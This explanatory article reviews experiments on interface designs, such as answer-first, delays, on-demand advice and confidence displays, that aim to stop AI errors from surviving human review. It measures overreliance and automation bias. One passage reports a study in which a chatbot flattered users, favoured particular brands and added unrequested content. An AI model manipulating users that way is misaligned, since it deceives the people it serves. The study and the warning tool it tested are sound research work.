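# Interface interventions to stop AI errors reaching final outputs

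## How an AI error reaches finished work and how studies count it

Interface interventions change how software presents an AI system's output to the person who will use it. A hospital might hide the AI's reading of a scan until the radiologist has entered her own. A code editor might shade the parts of a suggestion that the programmer will probably have to change. Both aim to keep the AI's mistakes out of the finished diagnosis or program. They change the review, the period (sometimes only a few seconds) when a person looks at the AI's output and decides what to do with it, but not the AI itself.

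Most of the research comes from human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and builds on older work about pilots and automated cockpits. Many of the experiments used a simulated AI or older, less capable models, so they are evidence about how people treat advice that may be wrong, not about how often current systems make mistakes.

### From suggestion to finished work

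The interface built for *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) makes it easy to see how an AI error reaches finished work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars marked which of 33 possible findings were present in X-rays of dogs. An AI tool gave a confidence figure for each finding, and the software put a red triangle next to any finding whose figure was 60% or higher. The radiologists chose "yes" or "no" for each finding, with "no" selected by default, and could note that they wanted a colleague's opinion. They could not return to an image after moving on to the next one.

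Suppose the triangle appears next to an abnormality that the dog does not have. A designer has three chances to stop that mistake before it gets into the record. The first is before the advice appears, when the software can hold it back until the radiologist has given an answer, asked for it or waited.

Next, the way the AI's output is presented can affect whether an error gets through. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked a finding as present 20% of the time when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% of the time when it was between 60% and 65%. The triangle probably explains this jump, since a difference of a few points in confidence hardly can.

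The last chance to catch an error is when the user decides whether to accept the AI's output, and the interface's controls determine how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had proposed. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort.

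People who spot an AI error also don't always change their work. In tests of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off on the rating scale and 55% of those that were four points off. But the experts rarely revised their own ratings, so a study that records only disagreement with the AI does not show what happened to the final work.

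Some errors leave nothing in the draft for a reviewer to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, distinguishes mistakes in a draft, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a binding precedent the draft never mentions. A lawyer can check the citation against a database, but she has to redo the research to find the missing precedent. Highlighting and confidence figures can't mark missing text, though an interface that gets her to do some of her own research beforehand might help.

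Designers have tried four approaches. Cognitive forcing functions make users think before accepting an AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Confidence displays use a number, word or mark to show how likely the AI's answer is to be right. Some programming tools highlight tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time) that are doubtful. The fourth approach makes answers easier to check, so that users are better off verifying them than taking them on trust.

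### Two kinds of mistake behind one accuracy figure

Error propagation means that an AI error survives the person's review and appears in the final output. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer from the AI. Underreliance is rejecting a correct answer that would have helped. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

In an invented example, an AI makes 100 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, and Anna reviews them all. She fixes 8 of the wrong suggestions and keeps 12, and she replaces 5 right ones with wrong answers. Her propagation rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and her underreliance rate is 5 out of 80, or about 6%. The finished work contains 12 + 5 = 17 errors, three fewer than it would without her review.

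Now add two more invented reviewers, Ben and Carla, who receive the same 100 suggestions.

| Invented reviewer | Wrong suggestions kept (of 20) | Right suggestions replaced with wrong answers (of 80) | Errors in the final work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12 (60%) | 5 (6%) | 17 |
| Ben | 2 (10%) | 15 (19%) | 17 |
| Carla | 17 (85%) | 0 (0%) | 17 |

All three produce work that is 83% accurate, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them. But they need different help. Carla should doubt the AI more, while Ben, who already catches nearly all its errors, would do better if he trusted it more. An intervention that made Anna work like Ben would cut propagation from 60% to 10% but leave the same number of errors in the finished work.

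The error rate also depends on the denominator. Anna's 12 surviving errors are 60% of the AI's wrong suggestions but 12% of all suggestions, and published studies use both measures.

Adopted errors are harder to count when the AI's output is an essay or a program and the user keeps only part of it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies of overreliance on these models still measure outcomes, chiefly whether users adopt correct or incorrect output. For long texts, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the output the user kept, for example by counting the edits between the AI's draft and the final version.

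### Automation bias

Overreliance is a behavior, and automation bias is one proposed reason for it. Mosier and colleagues formally define automation bias as the tendency to use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information ...", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software. Automation bias covers omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice.

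Not every accepted error comes from this bias. A reviewer may check a suggestion carefully and still miss the error, or may accept it on the reasonable belief that the AI is usually better at the task. Researchers therefore look for cases in which the advice seems to have changed a correct judgment to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In about 7% of cases, an expert gave a correct estimate alone but a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, although the experts' average performance improved with the AI. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between the two sessions, which this design cannot separate from the effect of the advice.

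Studies disagree about how common the bias is. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found it and four did not. All four that did not find it used experts doing tasks in their own field, while five of the nine that did had hired online workers with no stake in the result. But the effect can also be very large among experts working in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and less sharply, from 82% to 46%, among very experienced ones. However, the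 AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were deliberately correct to build the readers' trust.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. An experiment can test whether awareness is enough.

### The usual experiment

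In ordinary work nobody knows at the time which suggestions are wrong, so researchers plant the errors themselves. They assign participants to groups at random to even out differences in skill or attitude, then compare the group of interest with a control group.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The control group saw the recommendations unaltered. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer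 came from scored the diagnostic reasoning.

The control group scored 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained an error, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so scores presumably fell further when a physician read a wrong recommendation. The errors lowered scores despite the physicians' training, but the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

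The size of the gap depends on what the control group receives. Here it received correct advice, so the gap combines the harm of a wrong answer with the loss of a right one. A control group without AI would have isolated the harm. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) argues for two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone, and reanalyzes two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support. In the melanoma study, clinicians with AI support scored about 8 points above clinicians alone and about 2 points below the AI alone. Across all six comparisons, which covered melanoma and chest X-rays, clinicians with AI never beat both baselines.

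Researchers test an interface by keeping the AI's errors the same for everyone and varying the screen. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, randomly assigned 400 online participants to see a language model's advice either in its plain form or with one of three interventions. They sampled right and wrong advice for their logic questions at equal rates, and they state that the resulting scores don't show how accurate the model really is. The high error rate gives researchers enough wrong suggestions to study, whereas an AI that erred as rarely as a good real one would supply few, making the results on them statistically weak. However, participants get much less reliable advice than they would at work, and they may become warier because of it.

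### When the person answers first

In a one-stage design, the person sees the advice together with the question. In a two-stage design, the person answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Psychologists call the two-stage design the judge–advisor system, and it is still widely used. For example, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses it to study advice from several AIs at once.

A two-stage study records what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. If someone in a one-stage study gives the same wrong answer as the AI, researchers can't tell from the data whether she followed it or would have made the same mistake unaided. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker picks the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. For the same reason, Bo and colleagues dropped every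 trial in which the first answer already agreed with the advice.

For numerical answers a first estimate also allows a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, sees the AI's answer of 60 and settles on 50, she has moved halfway toward the AI's answer, so she gave its advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

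Asking participants for an answer before showing the AI's suggestion also changes how they behave, because they have now studied the problem and committed to an answer, and need a reason to change it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this sequence in *To Trust or to Think* as one of their cognitive forcing functions. Bo and colleagues chose it because online workers have little invested in the task, and they warn that one-stage studies of such people can produce "artificially high over-reliance rates". Their warning is fair for bored participants, but plenty of real software shows its suggestion immediately to users in a hurry, and for them the one-stage figure may be more realistic.

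The veterinary study compared radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start with radiologists who answered first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time, against 65% for the second. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With only eight and eleven radiologists in the two groups, these accuracy gaps could be due to chance, but they are consistent with how rarely those who answered first changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output (70 of 10,560). Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others.

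Other evidence on having people answer before they see the AI's answer is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) credits this order with reducing overreliance but also links it to underreliance. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) reports that some studies found better decisions when people answered first, while others found no difference in overall performance. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), answering first did not lower overreliance when the AI then explained why its choice was better than the participant's, possibly because a persuasive explanation undid the benefit.

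Studies can also undercount errors if they count only the wrong advice that people accept. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was wrong in 7.5% of cases. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, people decided alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. People accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions in the first condition and 0.9% in the second, so by that count answering first more than halved overreliance. But in another 1.92% of decisions in the second condition, the person's own answer matched the AI's mistake, so they saw no contradiction and did not reconsider. Including these decisions raises the total to 2.82%, which means that about 38% of the AI's wrong answers ended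 up in the final decisions when people answered first, compared with 28% when they saw the advice at once. It is debatable whether an error that nobody saw on the screen has "propagated", but the final decision is still wrong.

If everyone in a study answers before seeing the AI's answer, the control group has already received one intervention, so the study's overreliance figures are not directly comparable with those from a one-stage study. The difficulty of deciding what counts as success also affects four disputes about interface design. Researchers disagree about whether the interventions improve judgment or just make people trust the AI less, whether it is right or wrong. They also disagree about how much time it takes to catch each error. Some evidence suggests that users like the most effective designs least, which matters if they can switch them off. It is also uncertain how far results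 from short laboratory tasks apply to professionals who use the same tool every day.

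## The case for making people think before they accept an answer

People who use an AI tool all day can't examine every answer closely. After a few dozen suggestions, they form an opinion of the tool as a whole, and from then on they mostly act on that opinion. Researchers who favor cognitive forcing functions think this habit lets AI errors through, because even users who know enough to catch a mistake aren't prompted to use what they know. On this view, adding information to the screen does little good by itself, because users will glance at it as quickly as they glance at the answer. The researchers think the interface has to break the habit by making users think for themselves before they accept an answer.

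### Why explanations were not enough

Buçinca and colleagues made this argument to explain why showing people an AI's reasons had not stopped overreliance. Designers had hoped that people would notice when the reasons were bad. But in the studies that Buçinca and colleagues reviewed, people who received a wrong answer with an explanation still tended to do worse than they would have done alone, and some studies suggested that explanations made overreliance worse. Checking an explanation takes effort, which people avoid where they can. Many seem to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and never evaluate the explanation itself.

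The psychology behind this is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic judgment (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Fast judgment relies on rules of thumb and handles most everyday decisions well. Experts depend on it too, because much of expertise is recognizing patterns. But it also produces predictable errors, even in experts, and a person judging quickly may have no sign that a case needs more thought.

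Experiments on AI explanations give some indirect support for making people think before they accept an answer. Some ask participants to use an explanation to predict the AI's output, while others ask them to make a real decision with the AI's help. The results can differ, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task makes explanations look more helpful than they are because it forces people to study them. People making a real decision focus on that decision and give less attention to the AI's reasoning.

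Physicians faced the same problem long before they worked with AI. Diagnostic errors often come from a doctor who has the necessary knowledge but puts the information together badly. Buçinca and colleagues take their remedy from the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, who wrote about cognitive forcing strategies in 2003. He distinguishes teaching clinicians about common biases, in the hope that they will remember the lesson later, from forcing, which acts at the moment of decision. For example, a hospital might require a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out", or an explicit reason for ruling out another disease. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to plans drafted by an AI and traces it to aviation as well as medicine.

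Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which cognitive forcing improved diagnosis more than education did. The analogy with medicine is imperfect, though, because a good checklist reminds doctors of possibilities they may have overlooked, while hiding an AI's answer for half a minute only gives users time to think. The benefit depends on whether they use that time and know enough for the thinking to help.

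### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with a task that ordinary people could do. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something low in carbohydrates that would taste similar. They made each choice from a list of about ten options, so someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient 10% of the time and the best complete substitution about 1% of the time.

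A simulated AI correctly identified the high-carbohydrate ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second-largest source, which was a low-carbohydrate food. Participants could see the whole plate, so they had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestions immediately, along with an explanation that listed the ingredients it had recognized and gave figures for carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity. One version of this explained AI also displayed a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but held them back:

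- **On demand:** the advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **Answer first:** the participant chose alone, then saw the advice and could revise.
- **Wait:** a message stated that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not report, which left 199. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each design. Three of those 12 questions came with wrong advice.

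| Outcome | No AI | Explained AI | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the high-carbohydrate ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Made the best complete substitution when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Found the high-carbohydrate ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
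| Made the best complete substitution, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The best evidence for the argument from habit is that 49% of people working alone found the right ingredient in these photographs, but only 8% did when shown a wrong suggestion. Forcing people to think first restored some of that accuracy. Overreliance fell by 16 percentage points and the share of participants who chose some other wrong ingredient hardly changed, so the people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right answer instead of just rejecting its suggestion.

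Still, 27% is well below 49%. People in the answer-first design chose an answer unaided before they saw any advice. If they did as well at that stage as the participants without AI, quite a few of them must have switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, unless this design did much better than the other two.

Forcing also failed to raise overall performance. A gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions with wrong advice should have added almost 5 points to the total, but the total rose by only one, so people must have done worse on the other questions. The published averages imply that when the advice was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explained AI and about 67% of the time with forcing. These figures are rough because the averages include statistical adjustments. They suggest that forcing led people to reject some good advice, and that with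 an AI that was right 75% of the time, the gains and losses roughly canceled out. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. They might not, though, because people may learn to resist a better AI less.

Neither group did as well as the AI. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people who used the forcing designs. Forcing therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

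The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, but the experiment was too small to rank them. On average, about 44 people used each design with AI, and each person saw three wrong suggestions, so a sizable difference between waiting and answering first could easily have gone undetected. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than explained AI. Finding out which of the three elements is responsible for the effect requires studies that test them separately.

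### Waiting

Buçinca and colleagues expected a delay to help because people would use it to form a guess and then check the AI's explanation against that guess. Adding a delay goes against a long tradition in computing. Park (2020) notes in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* that experiments since before the personal computer have linked short response times to satisfaction and productivity, and that engineers have worked hard to shorten them.

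In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied how long an algorithm took to respond while people made judgments in simple visual tasks, both online and in person. When the algorithm responded more slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms "somewhat less". In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about their own estimates and how the algorithm reached its estimates, and to compare the two.

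This is close to the ideal result. If the delay had only made people suspicious, they would have followed the good algorithms less as well. But a designer who wants to stop errors from propagating cares most about the bad algorithms, and the effect was weaker for those. The result also concerns an algorithm's overall quality. Over several rounds, a person can learn that one algorithm is poor without getting better at spotting a good one's occasional mistakes, which are the usual problem with an AI that people have reason to trust. Park and colleagues suggest that a slower response might be worthwhile for parole decisions, but a parole board would need help catching those occasional mistakes.

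A delay can also change what people think of the answer itself. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić et al., 2020) found that people read slowness as a sign of effort from both humans and algorithms. They credit humans for the effort because they consider prediction hard for humans, but they consider it easy for algorithms, so they trust a slow algorithm somewhat less. This effect alone would make people reject good and bad advice alike, so it can't explain why Park's participants followed good algorithms more.

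With chatbots, a delay may instead make a wrong answer more convincing, because it can make the answer look more carefully considered. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a laboratory study by Tan and colleagues in which people who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin rated it as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. To study ordinary use, Chen and colleagues examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Some answers arrived late because the companies supplying the models were overloaded, so the researchers could separate the effect of delay from that of the answer's content. They found that slower answers had no detectable advantage in visitors' votes. However, each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points.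 The drop is small, but a follow-up question is one of the few ways a chatbot user can probe a doubtful answer.

The timing of a pause may matter as well as its length. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reports an experiment in which people answered science questions alone, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Extreme ratings triggered a 10-second delay on the next question. Some participants who rated their trust below 5 saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice appeared. Others who rated it above 8 saw the advice immediately but had to wait 10 seconds before answering. The pause after the advice reduced overreliance and improved final accuracy, but the pause before it did not improve accuracy or reduce inappropriate reliance.

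The experiment can't settle whether designers should put the pause before or after the advice, because the two delays had different purposes. Srinivasan and Thomason meant the "thinking" message to win over people who trusted the AI too little, and the later pause to slow down people who trusted it too much. Every participant had also answered the question before any delay began, so a wait before the advice couldn't prompt them to form a first opinion. In the meal experiment, the wait was the only prompt to form one. The result for the later pause is still useful to designers because it shows a benefit from a 10-second delay on selected questions. Buçinca and colleagues used 30 seconds on every question, which is a lot to ask of someone with a queue of cases.

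### Answering first

Requiring people to answer before they see the advice is the most direct way to make sure they have an opinion, since a delay only gives them time to form one. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The usual explanation is anchoring. People's judgments shift toward a number or suggestion they saw early, and people who have already answered have their own answer as an anchor.

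A person's own first answer can be a weak anchor. In Srinivasan and Thomason's diagnosis experiments, all the doctors wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the AI gave a wrong diagnosis that differed from theirs, they switched to it 8% of the time if their trust in the AI was not high, and 26% of the time if it was. Even doctors with high trust usually didn't switch, so answering first may well have protected them. But the experiments had no comparison group that saw the AI's advice immediately, so it is unclear how much of the doctors' resistance came from answering first.

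*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* compared people who saw an AI's suggestion at once with people who made their own choice first, and the result is discouraging. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a retired woman of 62 who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI, right in 71% of cases, explained why its choice was better than an alternative. The alternative was the choice most people would make or, for those who chose first, the participant's own choice. When the AI was wrong, 58% of answers matched its suggestion in the group that saw it at once, compared with 59% in the group that chose first. The study had 628 participants across five conditions after exclusions, so a large benefit would probably have been visible.

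Answering first seemed to help with meals but not with exercise. One likely reason is that the two experiments used different kinds of AI error. In the meal experiment, the AI overlooked a food that was plainly in the photograph, a mistake few people would make. In the exercise experiment, the researchers wanted less obvious errors, so the AI suggested the wrong answer that a model of ordinary people's choices ranked highest. Many participants would have picked it without any advice. A person who chooses the same wrong exercise as the AI sees her mistake confirmed, much like the people in the face-matching study whose own errors coincided with the AI's. Answering first can only expose an error when the person doesn't make the same mistake as the AI.

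Language models learn from human writing, so they may share some common human misconceptions. Asking people to answer a question themselves before they see the model's answer is therefore a better defense against an invented court case than against a popular myth about the law, which those people may also believe.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the more basic objection that cognitive forcing, as researchers have built it so far, still revolves around the machine's recommendation. The person does some thinking of her own, and then the software presents a case only for the AI's answer. An explanation of why the AI recommended Pilates does little to help her judge whether resistance training was the better choice.

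Some of Srinivasan and Thomason's other results fit this objection. When participants trusted the AI highly, the researchers showed them reasons why its answer might be wrong, and overreliance fell by 10% to 23% across three experimental settings. These participants had all answered first, so the opposing reasons reduced overreliance that answering first had not prevented. Showing opposing reasons on every question helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

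### Asking for the advice

With on-demand advice, users can work alone or click to see what the AI proposes. Buçinca and colleagues regarded this as a light form of forcing and expected people to take more interest in an explanation they had asked for. They also mentioned evidence that unrequested advice can provoke reactance, a tendency to resist advice that contradicts one's first idea. People who choose when to look may therefore be more willing to accept good advice.

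But a button keeps the advice away only from people who don't press it. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), almost everyone pressed it. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that rarely appear in online text so that their language model would get them wrong, which it nearly always did. Stronger models answered many of the questions correctly, so the experiments don't show how often current systems fail.

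In one experiment, 843 people either worked alone or could request the AI's advice. Another, with 853 people, was identical except that the advice appeared automatically. Some participants in each experiment earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| Condition | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 11% |
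| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 14% |

Without AI, participants in the on-request experiment answered 28% of the questions correctly when no money was at stake and 27% when it was. Access to bad advice lowered accuracy sharply, and by a similar amount whether people asked for the advice or were shown it automatically. Accuracy was slightly higher with advice on request, but the figures come from separate experiments with different participants, and differences this small could be due to chance.

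Participants who could press a button to ask for advice did so for an average of 5.3 of the six questions (88%) when no money was at stake, and for 4.5 when it was. Having to press the button hardly interrupted them. The payments seem to have had a larger effect, since they made people ask less often and answer more accurately.

In the experiments, the advice also made people more confident. In an earlier round with 812 participants, average reported confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. This is a problem for any intervention that relies on people to notice when they should think harder, because the participants who most needed to recheck their answers had become much more confident.

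However, the film questions were close to a worst case for on-demand advice. Few participants knew the answers, so most had good reason to ask the AI, and they had nothing to check its reply against. In the meal experiment, participants could still look at the photograph. A programmer who could write a function herself, or a doctor who already suspects a particular disease, may benefit more from on-demand advice than someone trying to remember a hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Advice on request also spares people who don't need the AI from seeing its errors, a benefit these experiments could not measure.

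### Who benefits

If forcing works by getting people to think, it might work best for those who enjoy thinking. Psychologists call this personality trait need for cognition. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studies in fields from advertising to health communication consistently find that people who score high on it look for more information and process it more deeply.

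Buçinca and colleagues gave participants a four-item questionnaire on the trait and split them at the median score. They worried that forcing might widen the gap between the two halves, since high scorers were already much better at the task. Across all questions with AI, high scorers found the right ingredient 67% of the time and low scorers 44%.

| Outcome when the AI was wrong | High scorers: explained AI → forcing | Low scorers: explained AI → forcing |
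|---|---|---|
| Found the high-carbohydrate ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Made the best complete substitution | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly benefited high scorers, but their figures support a milder conclusion. Low scorers tripled their success at finding the ingredient, a statistically significant gain of 17 points, compared with 21 points for high scorers. They fell behind high scorers in the next step, choosing a good replacement, where their improvement was not significant. Their drop in overreliance was not significant either, but they had followed the AI's mistakes less often to begin with, largely because they made more mistakes of their own.

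The researchers also tested each half separately. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ, particularly when each group is small. It is reasonable to suspect that the groups benefited unequally, and low scorers clearly gained some benefit from forcing.

Later studies have not settled whether need for cognition matters. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on loan applications with various kinds of AI help and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people with high and low need for cognition. The AI help was not designed to interrupt people, though, and their review of earlier work suggests that the trait matters mainly when people have to make an effort to get or use the advice. In two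 studies of music recommendations, for instance, need for cognition made a difference only when users had to open the explanations themselves, not when the explanations were always visible.

Even when people in the exercise experiment answered first, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in how much they learned from the AI's explanations. A related trait, actively open-minded thinking (the readiness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs), did matter for people who saw the explanation at once. Among them, open-minded participants got 52% of the questions right on the test that followed, and the others got 42%. Willingness to reconsider may be closer to what a reviewer needs than enjoyment of hard thinking, but a single comparison on a learning test is weak evidence for that.

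### Where forcing did not help

The most direct challenge comes from a 2026 psychiatry study in *Scientific Reports*, in which Vejandla and colleagues had 373 participants make decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies, using an AI that gave biased recommendations. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of those recommendations, particularly among participants with low need for cognition. That difference between participants fits Buçinca and colleagues' concern about unequal benefit.

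The failure may be because the answers in this task are harder to check than those in meal planning. A participant can confirm that a meal contains potatoes by looking again at the photograph, but thinking longer about whether a distressed person will become violent may reveal no fact that settles the question, leaving the AI's recommendation as plausible as before. Bias is also hard to catch one case at a time, because each recommendation can look defensible even when the AI treats one group more harshly than another across many cases.

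Changing the form of the advice may work better in such situations. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When a similarly biased AI flagged features of the case without recommending a response, participants kept their original, unbiased judgment, even though no one had to wait or answer first. Forcing and flags were tested in separate studies, so these results don't show which works better, but the flags did remove a bias of the kind that forcing left in place.

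Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment on chatbot manipulation rather than factual error. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with an AI that sometimes flattered them, favored particular brands or added things they hadn't asked for. In one condition, a separate program warned users when it detected manipulation. In another, it also required them to write a response. Participants without any protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The warning alone reduced this to 53.7%. Participants who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from having no protection.

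Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that repeated interruptions in a long conversation may compete for the user's attention, whereas most evidence for forcing people to think comes from single, self-contained decisions. With about 30 people in each condition, the experiment was too small to establish that the written response made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that the extra work protected users any further.

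## The case for showing how confident the AI is

Cognitive forcing adds the same effort to every answer, including the many that are right. Confidence displays are meant to show people which answers are doubtful, so that they can check those carefully and accept the rest quickly.

Anna, the invented reviewer from earlier, receives 100 AI suggestions, of which 20 are wrong, and has time to check only 50. If she picks them at random, she will come across about 10 of the errors. Now suppose a display shows her which 50 suggestions the AI is less confident about, and 18 of the errors are among them. If she checks those 50, she will come across all 18 in the same time.

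Showing confidence helps only if the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and Anna reads the display correctly. She also has to know or be able to find out something the AI doesn't know, because spotting a doubtful answer does little good if she can't replace it with a better one. In most experiments so far, people have responded to confidence displays roughly as designers hoped. Problems have arisen when the confidence figures didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well, or when people had no knowledge to add to the AI's.

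### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated AI states 80% confidence on 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

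An AI can score perfectly on this measure and still not help Anna. If 80% of its suggestions are right, it can get that score by stating 80% confidence in every one, a loophole that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. The figure would be correct on average, but it wouldn't help her tell which suggestions to check.

A separate measure, the area under the curve (AUC), captures what she needs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Here are three invented displays for Anna's 100 suggestions:

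| Invented display | Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% on all 100 (80 right) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 96% on 50 (48 right), 64% on the other 50 (32 right) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sorted but inflated | 99% on the first 50, 90% on the other 50 | 14.5 points | 0.75 |

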